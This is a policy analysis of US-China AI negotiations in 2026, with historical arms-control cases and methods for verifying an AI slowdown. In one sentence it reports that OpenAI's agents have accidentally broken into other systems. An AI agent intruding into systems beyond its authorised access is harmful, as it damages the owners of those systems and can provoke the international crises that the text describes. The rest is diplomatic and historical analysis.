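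On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict how companies deploy certain models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Like the American chip rule, the draft would limit what the other country can obtain but leave domestic developers free to go faster.

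### What the three summits produced

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Guo said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said the governments would also set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the talks ended without a signed agreement.

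In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to establish an AI dialogue, much as they had in May. *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Xinhua, 2026) said the dialogue's next round would take place in November. The leaders also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, which Bessent had proposed to Chinese officials in New York days before. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of that discussion.

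The channel addresses a real danger. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, as OpenAI's agents have broken into other systems, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. But the two governments have not said what counts as an incident or who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

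On 10 November Bessent described a coming dialogue in Shenzhen in which the two governments would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi talked about AI there on 19 November. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that a separate round of the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working.

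The same summits also created a Board of Trade. It first met by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting six days later, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. There was no similar announcement about AI, which suggests that the AI dialogue had not formally met, or had produced little that either side wanted to publicise, though officials may have met privately.

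The two governments have also started talks on AI before, and more than two years later they were still setting up a forum for them. Chinese state radio described a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, as the first in an intergovernmental AI dialogue, according to 24 Chasa. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said in September 2026 that officials had just held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade talks.

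### Where the official accounts differ

The two governments describe their agreements differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed to set joint ones | Both sides should communicate and coordinate on safety risks |
| Military AI | The leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions | AI in general should stay under human control |
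| Chips | China may buy only older ones | Absent from the summit account, though two ministries objected to the new rule |

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes how the two governments came to differ over the name. The White House announced an agreement on the term, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it, and China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. The difference is trivial in itself, but if the two governments give different accounts of a word, outsiders should be careful with either one's account of a larger concession.

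The difference over guardrails matters more. In Shenzhen, Trump said having safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" was positive. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. A day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account of the talks.

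The source for the agreement on military AI is a television interview with Bessent, and VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said at one point that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automatic air-defence gun that fires at an incoming missile might break the first rule but would comply with the second. Without an agreed text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

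### Fixing a lead or closing one

American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones, and a slowdown could preserve that lead or erase it, depending on the rule. Suppose the lead is eight months and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed:

| Rule | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Both stop for a year | China is still eight months of work behind |
| Both go at half speed | China needs 16 months to reach today's American level |
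| Nobody may go beyond today's American level | China draws level after eight months |
| Only China loses access to chips | The lead grows |

Beijing has reason to see the first two rules as keeping China in second place, and Washington has reason to see the third as letting China catch up. Even under a complete pause, China might close some of the gap by stealing or copying American models. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique.

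American officials have given Beijing good reason for its suspicion. In May Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, concluded after the November summit that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

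Some evidence supports Washington's suspicion too. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States will license, and Bessent says it is building its own chip industry instead. Giving up good foreign chips slows Chinese developers somewhat now, so the choice makes most sense for a government that expects a long competition and wants to be independent of its rival.

But the two governments' behaviour fits better with each expecting to do well enough in a race than with either seeing a slowdown mainly as a way to win. A government that saw a slowdown that way should be asking for one. Washington could try to lock in its lead by proposing that both sides stop, yet Trump called the idea a conspiracy. Beijing could try to close the gap by proposing a cap at the current American level, yet it attacked Amodei's essay and asked for a central role for the United Nations. Chris McGuire,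 a former National Security Council official, made a similar point about China's expectations, telling VOA that the country is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Trump's statements make a conditional offer of restraint from him hard to believe. He has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he repeated the line, with "SI" in place of "AI", at the press conference where he announced joint guardrails. Someone who thinks this appears to prefer racing while the other side holds back to mutual restraint. If Trump means it, a Chinese promise to hold back would give him a reason to speed up. Xi's statements about human control are consistent with either preference.

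Each government could act to show that its rival has misread it. Washington could give up some of its leverage by offering to relax the chip rules in return for a limit on training that it could check. Beijing could let outsiders examine its largest data centres and models. But Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements.

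### How earlier promises between the two governments fared

On 25 September 2015, Xi stood beside President Barack Obama in the White House garden and made two statements that could later be checked. He and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Xi also said China did "not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where China had been building artificial islands.

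The cyber pledge had some success. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted more than 60 active intrusions a month in early 2013 but fewer than ten by May 2016. Much of the decline came before the pledge, after the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and while China was reorganising its armed forces. Obama's government was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The pledge may therefore have confirmed a change that pressure had already started.

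American officials believed the improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two more alleged Chinese hackers, and officials said that China had violated the agreement, which China denied. In a 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). It is unclear whether distillation would break the 2015 pledge, because the pledge covered theft that a government carries out or knowingly supports, and companies can distil a rival's model on their own.

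Satellite images from 2016 showed anti-aircraft guns on China's artificial islands in the Spratlys, and by 2018 American officials were reporting missiles on three of them. China says it has the right to place defences on its own territory. Xi had stated an intention and had not defined "militarization", so Beijing could say he had broken no promise.

Washington could see the islands far more clearly than it could see hackers. But it had indictments and a threat of sanctions to use against the hackers, and no penalty ready for putting missiles on the islands. Detecting a breach of an AI slowdown would likewise be of limited use if nobody was willing to respond.

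In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. No breach is publicly known, but the statement did not provide for inspections, and both governments already had strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. It shows that they can agree on a statement about AI when neither has to change what it is doing. The 2026 understanding on military AI is unwritten, although it is much broader and would require more of both armies.

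It is easier to check whether China has kept its trade promises. *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026) reports that after the May summit, the White House announced that China would buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year and 200 Boeing aircraft. By late November, China was on track to meet a separate pledge on soybeans but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases. In 2025, it had promised to "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). A year later, rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war.

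Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, has said that China learned to carry out its side of a bargain in stages, which gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. This is a sensible precaution in trade, where either side can hold back the next shipment. In a slowdown, each side could likewise make a small cut and wait for the other to do the same. This method would work less well for a full pause, because a party that complied only in part would still be advancing.

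### American reversals

Beijing has its own reasons to doubt Washington, and many of them involve elections. In 2015 the United States, China and other powers reached a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but inspections could not keep the United States in the deal. Trump withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

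American AI policy has changed in the same way. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A week before Biden left office, his administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences. The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

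A government can change how it interprets a rule while leaving the rule in place. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power did not fall under its export rules. It now holds that supplying chips for such rentals to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A Chinese official negotiating a compute limit would want to know who will interpret it three years later.

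When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, he assured him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump will leave office in January 2029, but policy toward China may change sooner. The same article reports that Democrats intend to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

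A treaty would be harder to abandon than an executive order, though presidents have withdrawn from treaties too. China has no comparable elections, but a government can change course under the same leader, as China's did in the Spratlys.

### Which statements would be expensive to keep

Most of what the two leaders said about AI in 2026 cost them little. The acts and proposals around them vary more:

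| Statement or act | What it costs its maker |
|---|---|
| Trump's rejection of a slowdown | Almost nothing, since it asks nothing of American developers |
| Trump's joint guardrails | Nothing until the two governments define them |
| Xi's call for human control | Very little, since the Party wants control anyway |
| Humans in major military operations | Some speed in combat, if both armies comply |
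| Incident channel | Embarrassment, once a government has to report its own companies' accidents |
| American chip rule | Lost sales and a risk of Chinese retaliation |
| China's draft export controls | Some foreign business for Chinese AI companies |
| Limits on capability growth under the SAFE AI Act | Slower American progress whatever China does, if Congress passes it and regulators impose them |

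The chip rule is the clearest costly signal either government sent in the autumn, and its message is that Washington is determined to stay ahead. Washington accepted lost sales and risked a friendly summit to impose it. A longer lead might let American developers slow down without falling behind, as supporters of chip controls can argue, but Beijing cannot tell in advance whether Washington would use the extra time for safety or for going faster.

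Officials in Beijing attribute the latest restrictions to divisions within Trump's administration, according to The Straits Times. If so, they may learn more from the rule about who is winning an argument in Washington than about what the United States would accept in a deal.

The incident channel is the easiest place for either government to show good faith. Reporting an accident at one of its own companies would embarrass a government and might reveal how advanced that company's models are, so a government that was using talks only to gain time would be reluctant to do it. The rival government could often check the report against damage on its own networks.

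## Have rivals held back a dangerous technology without checking each other?

Governments have promised restraint over other dangerous technologies, and some kept their promises for years without admitting any inspectors. They could usually still check on each other, because satellites, spies, seismometers and aircraft that sample the air for fallout all work without a rival's consent. They had to trust each other about whatever these methods could not detect, which was very little in some cases and almost everything in others.

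### The nuclear test moratorium

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally stopping its nuclear tests. This put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. The United States and Britain finished the tests they had planned, and the Soviet Union resumed its own. By early November all three had stopped, and their diplomats were negotiating a test ban in Geneva.

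No treaty bound them in the meantime. The Soviet Union carried out two tests after the talks had opened. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, President Dwight Eisenhower replied that the United States would keep its suspension for the time being but would reconsider if the Soviets did not soon stop too. In August 1959 he extended the suspension by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time magazine reported. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that December, he declared the country free to test again but promised to announce any test beforehand. From then on the United States refrained from testing without having promised to. The Soviet government had said it would not resume testing unless a Western power did.

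Small underground explosions could be hidden, unlike large ones in the atmosphere. A December 1959 telegram listed in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* reported that foolproof detection was impossible and advised Washington to resume testing. In September 1961 the CIA (1961) still could not say whether the Soviets had tested secretly during the moratorium.

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly. For months Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had vowed not to be the first to resume testing, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). On 30 August 1961 his government announced that it would test again, and it exploded a bomb two days later. American analysts concluded that Moscow had probably decided in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months, according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*. They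 thought the crisis over Berlin had played a major part. Moscow also pointed to France, which had joined no moratorium and had tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Khrushchev may have meant his promise when he made it. According to the fuller text of the estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), Soviet leaders in early 1961 probably expected the United States to resume nuclear testing first and take the blame. When the United States did not, they had to choose between continuing to hold off and running the weapons tests their generals wanted.

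The Soviet preparations did not break the promise, which covered only explosions. The United States continued its weapons research too, and its scientists ran secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. But the Soviets were better prepared to resume testing. By the end of October they had tested bombs with estimated yields of 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology published by the advocacy group ICAAD. The United States took two weeks to respond with a six-kiloton underground test, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and almost eight months to resume atmospheric testing. Similarly, an AI developer could build data centres and prepare training data throughout a pause on training, then start a large run within days of leaving the pause.

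The three governments did better with a narrower promise. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions on its own. They left out underground tests because the Soviets would accept no more than three inspections a year and the Americans wanted at least seven. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors might discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

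A later set of moratoria has lasted much longer. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and Russia and China declared moratoria of their own. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) reports that American weapons laboratories see no current need for explosive tests because they can assess the stockpile by other means. The United States therefore gives up less by not testing than it did in 1961. However, the department believes that Russia has carried out some small tests since 1996, and in February 2026 American officials accused China of one, according to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

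### The ban on biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. The United States then destroyed its stockpiles and converted its weapons laboratories to other work. Nixon gave up little of military value, because germs spread unpredictably and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A ban would also keep a relatively cheap weapon away from weaker states.

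The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government joined the convention but expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian biotechnology organisation and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme. The United States had really given up its programme, but it had not shown the Soviets any evidence they could not explain away.

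Outsiders learned the truth slowly and mostly by chance. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. In 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in April 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect.

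Suspicion continued even after the admission. The United States, Britain and Russia arranged visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s amid disputes over access. The U.S. Department of State believes that Russia took over the Soviet programme and still has offensive biological weapons, which Russia denies. It also believes that China, which joined the convention in 1984, had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and says it cannot tell whether China ever dismantled it. Under these conditions, even a government that was complying would find it hard to prove it.

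By the end of 2024 the Biological Weapons Convention had 186 parties, and the State Department accused only Russia and North Korea of violating it outright. Most of the others have probably complied, but many never wanted biological weapons. The convention did least to restrain Moscow, the rival Washington was mainly concerned about.

### The parallel cuts of 1991 and 1992

The best example of rivals disarming on each other's word came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, including artillery shells, and remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and extended them in January 1992. By contrast, the two sides had spent nine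 years negotiating START, their first treaty to cut long-range weapons.

These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes them as political commitments that had no legal force and that neither side could verify. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (2018) credits them with deep reductions and notes that presidents can take such steps without waiting for their legislatures. The commitments left both sides some flexibility. Gorbachev promised to store many naval weapons instead of destroying them, and the United States implicitly kept the right to return weapons to its ships in a crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*.

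Both governments had strong reasons to act whether or not the other did. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and some of its warheads were in republics that would soon be independent countries. Both governments wanted those warheads back under Moscow's control. American nuclear shells in West Germany had been meant for Soviet armies advancing into Europe, and those armies were now going home, so Bush lost little if Gorbachev failed to respond. Other governments could also see part of what the United States was doing, since it was withdrawing weapons from allied territory, which it finished by mid-1992.

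Russia has said that it cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but nobody could count the weapons that remained in storage. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writes that doubts about Russia's compliance arose almost from the start. It contrasts Russia's secrecy with the United States' decision in 2010 to publish the size of its stockpile. When an American official suggested in 2004 that Russia had not fully kept its commitments, the Russian foreign ministry replied that the commitments were gestures of goodwill and had never been obligations.

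The remaining weapons still cause disputes. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, called Russia's larger tactical arsenal an "intolerable disadvantage". The initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service quickly, but left no agreed figure from which to negotiate further cuts.

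### What inspectors added

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

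The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. American intelligence officials believe that Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, which had built many missiles of the banned types.

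The departure of the inspectors may not explain why Russia cheated. Inspectors had made it hard to keep the old missiles in service, but they might still have missed a new one, because the treaty only allowed inspections at listed sites and the company that developed the new missile was not based at Votkinsk. American intelligence did detect the missile, but for five years after accusing Russia, the United States neither persuaded it to comply nor left the treaty.

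START, signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons and required regular inspections and detailed exchanges of data. It stayed in force until 2009, and the United States and Russia both made the required cuts. Its successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and capped deployed long-range warheads at 1,550, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The United States withheld data in response but also kept to the limits, and American officials reported no large Russian breach.

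New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with a conditional pledge much like those AI companies have made. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally accepted. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An American official, asked about reports of an informal deal, said he knew of none. The Kremlin's spokesman had said any such extension would have to be formal, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

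The United States and Russia can still count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, but they cannot easily see how many warheads each missile carries. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could add warheads faster if Washington abandoned the limits. That gives the United States a reason to keep to the limits even without a deal.

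Sceptics of arms control think that detecting a breach is often easier than responding to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements its opponents have abandoned. The biological weapons convention and the INF Treaty support this criticism, but the test moratorium does not, because Kennedy ordered new tests within days of the Soviet explosions. Moscow had announced those explosions itself, so there was nothing to dispute.

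### Why states refuse to be inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why honest governments often don't welcome inspections, even though inspections would make their promises easier to believe. Inspections that prove a state is keeping its promise can also show an enemy how to attack it. The paper calls this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. The watched state keeps a deal if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. If next year's payoffs count for 90 percent of this year's, this condition is

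0.9 × [*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *D* ≥ 0.9 × *s* × *G* − *k*

where

- *s* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a year
- *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded
- *D* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, which a cheat would lose
- *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the other side caught and punished it
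- *k* is the cost of the effort

Suppose *D* is 2, *G* is 8 and *k* is 0.5. If the effort has a 20 percent chance of success each year, the other side needs about a 40 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 89 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

Inspectors can raise *d*, but they may also make war more attractive. Suppose the two states have a total of 10 to divide, and the watching state could expect 7 from attacking now. The watched state could expect 1 from such a war, or 9 once it had the weapon. If inspections revealed enough targets to raise the value of attacking to 8, no deal could survive in the case with a 20 percent chance of success. The watching state could get 8.2 by accepting the deal for a year and then attacking, and the watched state could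 expect 1.84 by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm. A deal would have to give them at least 10.04 in total to keep both in it, which is more than the 10 available.

Rivals can limit weapons without inspectors when they can detect cheating by other means. Between the world wars the great powers limited their largest warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could reveal any serious cheating. The limits held until the mid-1930s. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Those limits would have needed inspections, because civilian factories could switch to military aircraft and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the late 1960s satellites improved enough for the United States and the Soviet Union to count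 each other's missile silos, and in 1972 the two countries agreed on limits without inspections.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. It had reason to fear them, because they wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him and had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A Chinese refusal to open AI data centres to Americans would likewise be weak evidence that China intended to cheat.

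Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. Early in the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides agreed to inspect fewer sites and to use a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence.

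Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military build-up in the past two centuries. The stakes were therefore high, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that build-up. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats proving compliance as only part of the difficulty, since adversaries must also be willing to negotiate.

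### The scientists' moratorium

Biologists briefly paused some experiments in 1974 without inspectors. They had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and promised to do so themselves.

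In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep the most dangerous experiments banned. In 1976 the US government issued binding rules for the research it funded. No breach of the seven-month moratorium is publicly known.

Conditions favoured the moratorium. Few laboratories could do the work, their scientists mostly knew one another, and anyone who made a discovery through a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it to get credit. The signatories controlled their own laboratories, whereas most of the AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter could not stop their companies' research. The moratorium also covered only a few kinds of experiment, so biologists could continue most of their other work.

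In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing Harvard to clone the gene for insulin. It used a piece of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet certified as safe. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it in *Science* that September.

Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA while their government was preparing to use the same techniques in its secret weapons programme. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The pause is therefore better evidence of restraint among academic colleagues than of restraint between rival states.

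### How the cases compare

| Case | Promise | Means of checking | Breach and how it came to light | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Explode no nuclear weapons | Fallout and seismic detection, weak for small underground tests | The Soviet Union announced that it would resume | Almost three years |
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | Develop and keep none | Intelligence only | Soviet programme, revealed by an accident, defectors and Yeltsin | The United States stopped in 1969; the Soviet Union never did |
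| Presidential initiatives, 1991–92 | Withdraw many tactical weapons and destroy some | Almost none for stored warheads | Doubts about Russian cuts, never settled | Large cuts within a few years; some limits may still hold |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Have no medium-range land-based missiles | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Russian missile, detected by American intelligence | About 20 years before the suspected tests; 31 in force |
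| START, 1991 | Cut long-range weapons | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | No major breach of the limits | 15 years in force |
| New START, 2010 | Cap long-range weapons | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023, then intelligence | Russia openly refused inspections | 15 years in force |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Postpone certain experiments | Publication and contact among colleagues | None known during the moratorium | Seven months |

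### Whether AI resembles the successes

Declarations worked best when the parties were giving up something they no longer valued much. The artillery shells of 1991 had lost most of their purpose, and American laboratories now have little need for nuclear tests. By contrast, companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to frontier AI, and the American and Chinese governments expect it to bring military and economic power. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control is closer to the 1991 cuts. A short delay such as Anthropic's may resemble the scientists' pause, since the company gives up far less than it would by stopping for years.

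Other governments could watch some of the earlier restraint as it happened. Restraint on AI would be only partly visible. A large data centre takes time to build and is as hard to hide as a battleship in a shipyard, so rivals could notice if one side stopped building them. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, much as a factory between the wars could make airliners or bombers. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons. Reliable limits on training would probably need some kind of access or technical monitoring, but limits on new construction might not.

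In 1991 the American and Soviet governments also wanted each other to succeed, because both feared that Moscow would lose control of its warheads. Leaders of American AI companies and many of their employees say they have a similar fear of losing control of AI, but Trump and Xi have not publicly offered to slow its development. A serious accident might change that, as the Soviet collapse changed thinking about tactical weapons within weeks. An accident could also make each government more determined to build defences before its rival did.

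The test moratorium is the closest historical parallel to a pause on frontier AI. Governments stopped tests they still considered valuable, continued the related research, and could check only part of what their rivals did. Almost three years passed without a known test, and a similar period without more capable AI models would be valuable to people who want more time for safety research. But nuclear tests improved weapons that both sides already had in large numbers. A developer that broke a pause on AI might gain a lead that grew while its rivals were still restarting, so a breach could be more dangerous.

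These findings come from seven cases, chosen because they are well documented and differ in how the parties checked each other. Six involve the United States and Moscow, and several depended on the same improvement in relations at the end of the Cold War. Historians also cannot count breaches that nobody discovered. If an accident and a few defectors had not exposed breaches of the biological weapons convention, it might now look like a success for trust.

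The cases also cannot show how much difference inspections made. The INF Treaty lasted ten times as long as the test moratorium, but governments accepted its inspectors only after deciding that they wanted the missiles gone and could tolerate being watched. Inspections probably would not have produced the same result if neither side had wanted the deal.

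## Can anyone check whether an AI slowdown is being kept?

Even if the United States and China both wanted a slowdown, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping to the rules. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, but outsiders cannot see what the chips inside are computing. Most tools that could reveal this are still designs or small prototypes.

### What a verifier has to establish

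An outsider would want to know where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether research is advancing in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that every developer confidentially declare its large stocks of chips and what it uses them for. A verifier, which could be a rival government or an international agency, would then check four things:

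1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre is missing from the declaration.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks and would choose the weakest. If three checks each caught 95 percent of violations and the fourth caught 30 percent, the verifier would catch a careful cheater about 30 percent of the time.

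Baker and colleagues' proposal covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose that scale partly to keep inspectors out of smaller computing centres and people's own computers. But researchers can test a new idea on far fewer chips, so inspectors would learn little about secret research by measuring computing power.

### Finding the chips

The fourth check, finding hidden computing capacity, may be the weakest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that this part is the most likely to fail as AI needs less computing power. It cites counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the facilities holding only about 3 million (15 percent). Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public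 sources, so governments could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

Large data centers are easier to detect than small ones. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Small sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Even a large site could escape notice if a government worked hard enough to hide it.

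New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

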